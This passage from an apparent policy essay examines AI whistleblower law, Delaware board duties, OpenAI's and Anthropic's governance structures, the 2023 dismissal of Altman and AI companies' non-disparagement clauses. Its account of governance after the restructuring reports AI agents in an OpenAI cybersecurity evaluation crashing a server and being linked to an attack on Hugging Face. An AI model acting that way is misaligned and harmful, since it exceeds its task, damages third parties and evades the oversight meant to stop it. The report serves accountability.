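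The Act would not remove every contractual threat. It protects only a "lawful act", and a company could argue that copying its files was unlawful. It gives no express immunity from a claim like the one General Dynamics won against Mary Cafasso, although an employee could argue that such a lawsuit was retaliation. It also has no counterpart to the SEC's Rule 21F-17, so a company could leave an overbroad clause in its contracts and face no penalty until it acted against someone.

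### The bill's progress in Congress

Five senators from both parties joined Grassley in introducing the bill, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, later listed a sixth, Elissa Slotkin. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House version the same day. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups supported the bill in a letter to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy.

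In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as something it must pass.

In late September 2026, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps as long as no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, without naming an objector or giving a reason.

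One senator is enough to defeat such a request. On 16 September Rand Paul had blocked John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and feared that a broad mandate would reach search engines and medical software. Grassley's bill is also broad, but a rule against punishing people for reports burdens a hospital much less than a rule about how to build its software.

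The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. That need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, and Representative Ted Lieu, who co-sponsors the House version, will join the Democratic leadership. But any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the House version had not had a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and neither had a larger package of AI proposals that includes support for whistleblowers. At the start of December, the bill could still pass as part of the defence bill, though the attempts to add AI provisions described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concerned chip exports.

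### What 30 earlier cases suggest

No American law like this has existed for AI, so evidence about how it might work has to come from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. The cases were drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each case, Beri and Baker spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields. They gave a range when the sources were unclear about whether some cases had a feature. The low figure counts none of the unclear cases as having it, and the high figure counts all of them.

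At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. That figure may be too high, because people rarely admit to a reporter that they acted out of spite, but Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. At least a third of the whistleblowers also bore a grudge, and 27% had some financial incentive. The most common deterrents were fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report, each present in at least 40% of cases.

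At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. This supports the case for Grassley's bill made by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who stressed employees' "firsthand knowledge" of dangerous practices (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Most of the 30 reported within a year of discovering the problem. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider.

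Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

These figures support the reformers less directly than they seem to. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample is small and contains only well-known cases in which the report had an effect. It leaves out employees who told a manager about a fault and saw it fixed, because those cases do not become well known. The sample therefore cannot show how often internal channels work, and it probably overstates retaliation, because retaliation helps to make a case famous. It does show that when internal reporting fails, people with serious and accurate complaints often suffer badly for pursuing them.

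Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive and investigate reports about AI:

- pay informants a large share of any sanction;
- set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law;
- ban retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint;
- offer witness protection where there are threats of violence;
- accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform;
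- protect informants' identities with strong cybersecurity;
- employ enough staff to process tips properly;
- publicise the programme, including through mandatory training;
- build trust in it, for example through public endorsements;
- advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

Grassley's bill would ban retaliation but create no such office. The advice service could be especially useful, because an engineer could ask what to report, and which documents she needs to prove it, before doing anything irreversible. The office's other functions would depend on adequate staffing. The SEC's programme receives tens of thousands of tips a year, and Beri and Baker cite critics who complain that only 30 to 50 people sort them.

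### Whether to pay people who report

Protection from retaliation at best leaves an employee where she was before she spoke. Supporters of financial rewards think that is too little for someone who risks a very well-paid career in a small, close-knit industry. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions that result from their tips, and its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker would pay AI informants a higher percentage unless the sanctions were very large. Only four people in their sample used a formal process that could have paid them, so the cases are little evidence of whether payment encourages reporting. Beri and Baker rely instead on economic theory and on a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

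Opponents worry that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that a false tip does little harm to compliance unless the office believes it. Companies would have less reason to obey the law if they expected to be fined either way. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, so a reward programme can be very selective. The objection is therefore mostly about the work of reading the tips that earn no award.

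Payment might also weaken moral motives, and the experimental evidence on this is mixed. People might bypass their employer to claim the money, though a programme could discourage this by paying more to those who had reported internally first. Collusion is easier to prevent. The reward must always be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an informant could break the law together and share the profit.

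A percentage reward depends on a sanction, which is a serious limitation for AI. Lieu's separate AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day. At the SEC's rates, a tip that exposed ten days of violations could earn $2 million to $6 million, enough to matter even to a well-paid engineer, but a tip about a dangerous but lawful model would earn nothing. Rewards can therefore help to enforce existing rules, but they would not help the people the 2024 letter was mainly about. Grassley's bill offers no rewards. According to Legal 500, an AI employee seeking one must use other laws, such as the SEC's programme for securities fraud or the False Claims Act for fraud on the government.

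### Going to the press or the public

The hardest demand in the letter is its last one, protection for people who publish confidential information. The signatories argued that as long as the government did not oversee these companies effectively, the public had to do it, and needed to know what was going on.

Congress has not moved quickly since then. In September 2026 it had three AI bills before it and no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Until Congress passes something similar, a federal official who hears about a lawful but dangerous model may have no clear power to stop it. Publicity sometimes works faster. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned its exit terms without a regulator's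 order, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign them and the press reported on them.

The security objection is that nobody can take back a publication. Defenders of the 2016 trade-secret immunity give the same reason for limiting it to disclosures made to officials and lawyers. The objection is strongest against publishing a security vulnerability, one of the two things Grassley's bill covers, because the company may need weeks to fix it.

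False alarms also do more harm when they are made public. An employee may see one alarming test result without knowing that another team has already dealt with it. An official can ask the company for the rest of the evidence, but a company facing a public accusation may have to either leave it unanswered or reveal more confidential material. Journalists check stories but cannot compel a company to produce its records, and someone who posts on social media need not check anything. If several alarms turn out to be mistaken, people may ignore a later one that is accurate.

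Going to the press is risky for the employee too. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample are known to have sought anonymity, and all four gave their material to journalists or WikiLeaks. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost their anonymity.

The letter's signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They proposed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, employees should use it first and go public only if it failed. Until such a process existed, employees should remain free to go public. European Union law already protects some public disclosures under broadly similar conditions.

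The case for protecting publication depends on what counts as failure. It is strong if nobody answers the employee within a fixed time, or if the harm is about to happen. It is less clear if a regulator investigates promptly and concludes that she is wrong. Protecting her anyway would let any employee overrule the regulator about what stays secret, but refusing would leave no remedy against a regulator who was complacent or too close to the industry.

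Limiting what she may publish makes this choice less stark. A statute could protect her if she describes the danger and the official response in general terms, without revealing technical secrets or users' data. Voters and journalists would then know enough to start asking questions.

Grassley's bill does not go this far, but it leaves an indirect route to the public. It protects a report to any member of Congress and does not require the member to keep the report confidential. An employee whose warning has stalled at an agency could take it to a senator, who could question the company at a public hearing. The senator might misjudge which details were safe to reveal, but someone other than the employee would have considered the question before anything became public.

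## The case for relying on boards and company structure

The main attraction of relying on boards is that directors are already entitled to see a company's secrets, whereas a senator who receives a warning has to learn them before she can judge it. If directors can read the test results, question the staff and stop a release, they can protect the public without anyone publishing anything. They can also act on a danger when the company has broken no law.

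The signatories of the 2024 letter doubted that company structures would achieve this. Directors may care more about revenue than safety, and they know only what someone tells them. Delaware corporate law bears on both problems. It governs directors' duties at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, which are all Delaware corporations though they operate mainly from California.

### What directors and officers must do

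Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. But directors may not knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people, the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." If an AI company's directors decided to hide an incident that SB 53 required the company to report, in order to protect a funding round, they would breach their duty to the company as well as cause it to break the law.

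Directors are more often unaware of lawbreaking at their company than willing to vote for it. The Delaware Court of Chancery addressed that problem in *Caremark* (1996), saying that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court settled that directors are liable if they completely failed to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Both require bad faith, so a board with a mediocre system usually wins. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

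*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a plaintiff can sometimes get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received a series of worrying test results, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers must report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own system for monitoring it and could not rely on the company passing routine government inspections.

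Model safety is arguably just as central to a company that sells frontier models, but *Marchand* was about a regulated danger. Delaware courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for risks that don't involve breaking the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, although the full board had apparently not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law or that the directors acted in bad faith. A board that failed to ask about a lawful but dangerous model would have a similar defence.

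SB 53 weakens that defence in California, where a board that never asks whether the company follows its published safety framework is now neglecting a legal obligation. The law also requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly reports on concerns raised through the internal channel, which makes it harder for them to claim they were unaware of those concerns.

The *McDonald's* decision of January 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The Court of Chancery held that an officer must gather information about the area he runs and report red flags to his superiors or the board. In March it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they knew of it. An AI company's head of safety, if he is an officer, therefore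 has to tell the chief executive or the board when he learns that nobody was monitoring a dangerous test. If he learned this from an engineer, the duty does not bind her, because she is not an officer, and it does not protect her for telling him.

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. The statute does not specify how much weight each deserves. Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Section 365 therefore helps directors who want to spend money on safety but fear a complaint from investors, though it does little to compel unwilling directors to spend it.

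### Who can enforce these duties

The claims against directors and officers belong to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring them. Since directors are reluctant to sue themselves, the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the wrong and must usually show that the board cannot judge the claim fairly.

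| Duty | Who owes it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Do not knowingly break the law | Directors and officers | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf |
| Maintain and heed a reporting system | Directors | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf |
| Pass red flags upward | Officers, mainly for the areas they run | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf |
| Balance interests under section 365 | Directors of a public benefit corporation | Holders of 2% of the shares; in a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less |
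| Serve a nonprofit's mission | Directors of the nonprofit | Chiefly the state attorney general |

Employees don't appear in the table because directors owe them none of these duties as employees. An engineer who owns shares could sue as a shareholder, but holding options or units that have not yet become shares generally isn't enough. Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the stated public benefit.

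Shareholders can ask to inspect company records before they sue. In 2025 Delaware largely limited this right to formal documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. The right will often not cover a safety engineer's email that never reached the directors, even though that email may be the best evidence that the reporting system failed.

Derivative suits sometimes change how a board works. In 2025, Alphabet settled one over its antitrust violations by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. But that suit concerned breaches of established law that had already cost the company money. If an AI company profited from releasing a dangerous model, a shareholder would have trouble identifying any loss to the company.

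### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's structure is meant to make up for these weaknesses by giving a nonprofit power over the business. Since October 2025 that nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Foundation would own around a quarter of the business, alongside Microsoft, SoftBank, employees and other investors. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also a power to remove them.

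OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed the plan after pressure from attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. They had leverage because attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

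Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the fullest public text of these, says that the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they deal with safety and security. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, the ordinary balancing under section 365 applies.

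The difference matters when safety is expensive. Suppose the directors learn that another month of testing would cost the company a billion dollars in sales. Under section 365, they could weigh that loss against the danger. Under the mission-only rule, they could not consider the loss to investors. A director determined to release early could still argue that revenue pays for research and that an early release helps humanity, so the rule removes only one of the reasons for rushing.

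The Safety and Security Committee applies the rule most directly. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders. The committee now belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. The committee can require safety measures, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give it an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions.

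Under the agreement, if the Foundation and the company disagree about what staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs from the company, the Foundation's board decides. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up important rights attached to its special shares. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

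These terms bind OpenAI more firmly than a company policy would, but it is hard to find someone with both a reason to enforce them and the information to do so. Shareholders can bring derivative suits, but few will want to enforce the mission-only rule, because it requires directors to ignore shareholders' profits. The attorneys general have a reason to enforce the terms, but they depend largely on what OpenAI tells them. Employees may have the information, but the California agreement is only between OpenAI's nonprofit and the Attorney General, and it gives employees no right to sue. The Foundation's board may also give up its special shares, subject to its legal duties and the notice to Bonta's office.

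### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect part of the board. Under the original design, they would elect one of five directors at first, then a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees own no Anthropic stock. They receive notice of certain major decisions, but they don't run the company or approve individual models.

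Anthropic designed the trust so that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a precaution for an untested arrangement, since trustees could turn out to be incompetent or captured. But if enough investors agreed, they could also remove the check in the kind of conflict it was designed for. The company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but employees cannot do so as employees. Because the trust is not a charity like OpenAI's nonprofit, no attorney general has made a comparable public agreement to supervise it.

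DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company in which Google's two founders hold roughly half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. Both boards must obey the law and oversee how their companies comply with it, but neither company has a charter that puts safety ahead of shareholders' interests.

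The duty to oversee compliance can still have an effect in such companies. Shareholders took Meta's directors to trial in Delaware in 2025 for allegedly letting the company break a federal privacy order. The defendants settled on the second day for $190 million, a figure disclosed later. The shareholders had a specific government order to cite, and nobody has yet had anything as definite to use against a board over AI safety.

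xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by 2024. Elon Musk has since merged it into his rocket company SpaceX, as Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, reports. SpaceX moved its own incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's cases do not bind its board. Texas lets listed companies, and some others, demand that a shareholder own up to 3% of the stock before she brings a derivative suit. In a company of SpaceX's size, that would exclude almost everyone except the largest investors.

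### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). A listing would make the balancing duty easier to enforce. Investors currently need 2% of the company's shares to sue under section 365. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that stake is a quarter of the company, 2% is worth about $16 billion, and only a handful of investors could sue. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. But most of the new plaintiffs would be investors who bought shares to make money, and they could just as well complain that the directors had been too cautious.

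Under the California agreement, OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with a narrow exception. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a public offering. A federal rule requires listed companies to let employees send confidential, anonymous complaints to the board's audit committee, but it covers only accounting and auditing, so an engineer worried about a model would still depend on the company's own channel.

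### November 2023

The best-known test of a safety-minded board came before any of these agreements. OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

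In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She repeated part of this account under oath in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Newsday reported her testimony that Altman's dismissal had "no one single cause" but followed "a pattern of behavior". The process leading to the dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns to her.

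Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the directors what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reported. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, said Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

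Altman denied this, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed some of the conflict to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk, who runs a competing AI business, lost the case, but that does not settle who was right about 2023. Several of the witnesses against Altman had taken part in removing him. Still, three senior people gave broadly consistent accounts under oath.

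OpenAI's new board had already commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published a summary, which said that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said that his dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check what information the directors had asked for or what Altman had told them. The company did adopt new governance guidelines and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors.

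The crisis is a problem for people who would rely on boards, because this board had both the legal power and the public duty that they recommend. Its best information came from a director who also worked at the company and was willing to spend a year collecting it. An ordinary researcher with the same evidence would have had no part in the board's decision. The directors also failed to explain their decision. The staff they needed to keep had a large financial interest in the company's success, partly because of a planned sale of their shares, and investors wanted Altman back.

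Defenders of the new structure can reply that the directors acted hastily, without consulting key people or giving Altman a chance to answer, and that a committee with a defined role would do better. The 2025 agreements address part of the problem by letting the committee hold up a single release without dismissing the chief executive. They do less to ensure that the committee is fully informed. Kolter is entitled to everything the company regularly shares with its directors and any further safety information it shares with them, but the agreement doesn't entitle him to information that managers withhold from the directors.

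### How the agreements worked in their first year

Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial is the strongest public evidence that the structure can work. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. An employee with a right to warn might have needed months to achieve the same thing. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has publicly explained what the problems were, so outsiders can't judge how serious the committee's interventions were.

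Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and rated five as kept. It presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It called three potentially noncompliant, one partly kept, one uncertain and two not yet due. This verdict is milder than a reader might expect from a group that had opposed the restructuring. The eight presumptions also show how little outsiders can check. For example, neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor OpenAI's definition of a "safety and security" decision is public.

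One of the three potential breaches concerns the mission-only rule, and the main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later, before the attack. Not For Private Gain thinks that the company could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and California made a similar allegation when it sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

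Whether the committee knew about the June warning is not public, and under *Caremark* this matters a great deal. OpenAI has a board committee for safety, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that it had no oversight system. To show that the directors consciously ignored the danger, she would have to prove that they knew about it. If the warning never got past the staff who handled the evaluation, that failure in reporting would probably protect the directors from liability. The mission-only rule has the same weakness, because directors cannot put safety first in a decision they don't know about.

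The other two potential breaches concern the people who are supposed to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this work, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But if part-time directors have no staff of their own, they must rely on the managers they oversee to tell them what to look at.

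The remaining problem is whether directors are independent. The company's own board decides whether a director has a relationship that could compromise his judgment. Two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are substantial customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreements, adds that Altman and a fellow director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Such interests give directors a personal reason to want the business to grow quickly, though they don't show that anyone made a bad safety decision.

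Since the assessment, OpenAI has dealt with one of its criticisms. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He will observe the company's board without a vote. The agreements required a second director who served the Foundation alone. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets this requirement, but notes that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

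Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he knows both companies' arrangements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and did not ask the public to trust either arrangement. OpenAI had also said in August that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Neither his appointment nor the committee's oversight shows what the committee knew beforehand. The company's first annual public report on its mission, due around the end of October, would be a natural place to disclose that.

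### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the federal government endorsed a version of the same idea when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

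The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Monitor models during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

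The fourth layer addresses the weakness that November 2023 exposed, because an outside auditor who reports to directors gives them a source of information that the chief executive does not control. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The accord also does not make the auditor's findings public or protect an employee who talks to the auditor.

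Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". At Meta or xAI, the members of an independent committee would keep their seats only as long as the controlling shareholder wanted them.

Delaware law could still give the accord some legal force. Reports to a board committee are formal board papers, which shareholders may be able to inspect. If an auditor warned the committee that the company was violating SB 53 and the directors did nothing, a shareholder would have the evidence of conscious neglect that *Caremark* plaintiffs usually lack. The risk of such a lawsuit gives directors a good reason to act on the reports, though it also gives cautious managers a reason to keep them bland.

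OpenAI announced its first outside assessments under the accord on 16 November, with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

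## Whether unenforceable clauses still keep employees silent

An outside evaluator such as Apollo can negotiate what it may publish before it starts work, while a departing employee usually gets a finished document and a deadline. A court will refuse to enforce an unlawful term in that document, but only after the employee has broken it and the company has pursued her. Whether the law needs to do more than make such terms void depends on whether employees obey them anyway.

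### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

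The secrecy term made the other terms more effective, because an employee deciding whether to sign could not easily find out whether earlier leavers had refused or what had happened to them. It also misled outsiders, who could reasonably assume that a safety researcher who left OpenAI and said nothing had no complaint.

The threat to equity was spread over several documents. According to Piper's follow-up report, the documents that set up the equity scheme gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' units or exclude them from the sales it organised. A termination letter told leavers that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units. The release, which contained the non-disparagement clause, set a shorter deadline. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some people had only a week to sign the agreement or give up their equity, which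 left very little time to find a lawyer who understood an unusual equity scheme.

Sam Altman apologised publicly on 18 May, writing that he "did not know this was happening and I should have." Four days later Vox published leaked documents that made his claim harder to believe. They reportedly showed that Altman, the chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and the former head of personnel Diane Yoon had signed papers containing the equity provisions, and that the chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disclosure agreement. The executives may not have read every clause, since lawyers draft these documents and chief executives sign many of them. But Vox also published messages in which OpenAI staff warned departing employees that refusing to sign could affect their equity, so the company was using the provision.

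Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in equity at stake, and he wrote on the forum LessWrong that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to say he had given something up, and his comments helped reporters find the story. According to Gizmodo, most other employees gave in.

OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. Nobody has produced a case that contradicts this, and Kokotajlo did not lose his units. But this made little difference to whether the clause kept people silent, because an employee leaving in 2023 had a document under which she could lose her equity and no way of knowing that the company had never used that power.

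On 23 May OpenAI began releasing former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual, and said it was removing the clause from its exit papers. In July it told a group of senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former employees. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024), OpenAI said it notified people in May, then sent a second message and updated the relevant documents in July. The office asked for copies of both messages, which was sensible because a release does little for a former employee who hasn't heard about it.

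Some people criticised OpenAI publicly before it released former employees from the clause. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher, posted her own criticisms on 22 May. Their posts show that not everyone stayed silent, but not how many others would have spoken without the clause. Senator Warren's office observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have aired safety concerns only after a product was released. The exit terms might explain part of that, but fear of dismissal would explain it just as well, since anyone who objects publicly before a product release usually still works at the company.

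After removing the clause, OpenAI still controlled when people could sell their units. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least one company-run sale, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Later that month, according to CNBC, OpenAI told unit holders that everyone would have the same limit and could sell at the same time. This removed the penalty for leaving but did not give former staff a right to sell, because OpenAI decided whether to hold a sale. A critic who fully trusted the May release could still worry about being left out of the next sale.

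### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had to make a smaller correction soon afterwards. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there in July that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

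McCandlish wrote that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Anthropic also promised not to enforce the old agreements against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

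These terms were less coercive than OpenAI's. A severance agreement offers a departing employee money she would not otherwise receive, and if she refuses to sign, she keeps everything she has earned. OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. But some former employees of both companies thought they could not even mention the agreement, and both companies began to change their terms only after the first reports about OpenAI.

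Anthropic's first correction also depended on what counted as a safety concern. If a former employee wanted to write that the company's lobbying was cynical, she and the company's lawyers might disagree about whether that was a safety concern or a political one. Neel Nanda, who had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic, wrote that the company later released him from all of it, so he no longer had to work out which criticisms it allowed.

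### An illustration of what a probably void clause costs

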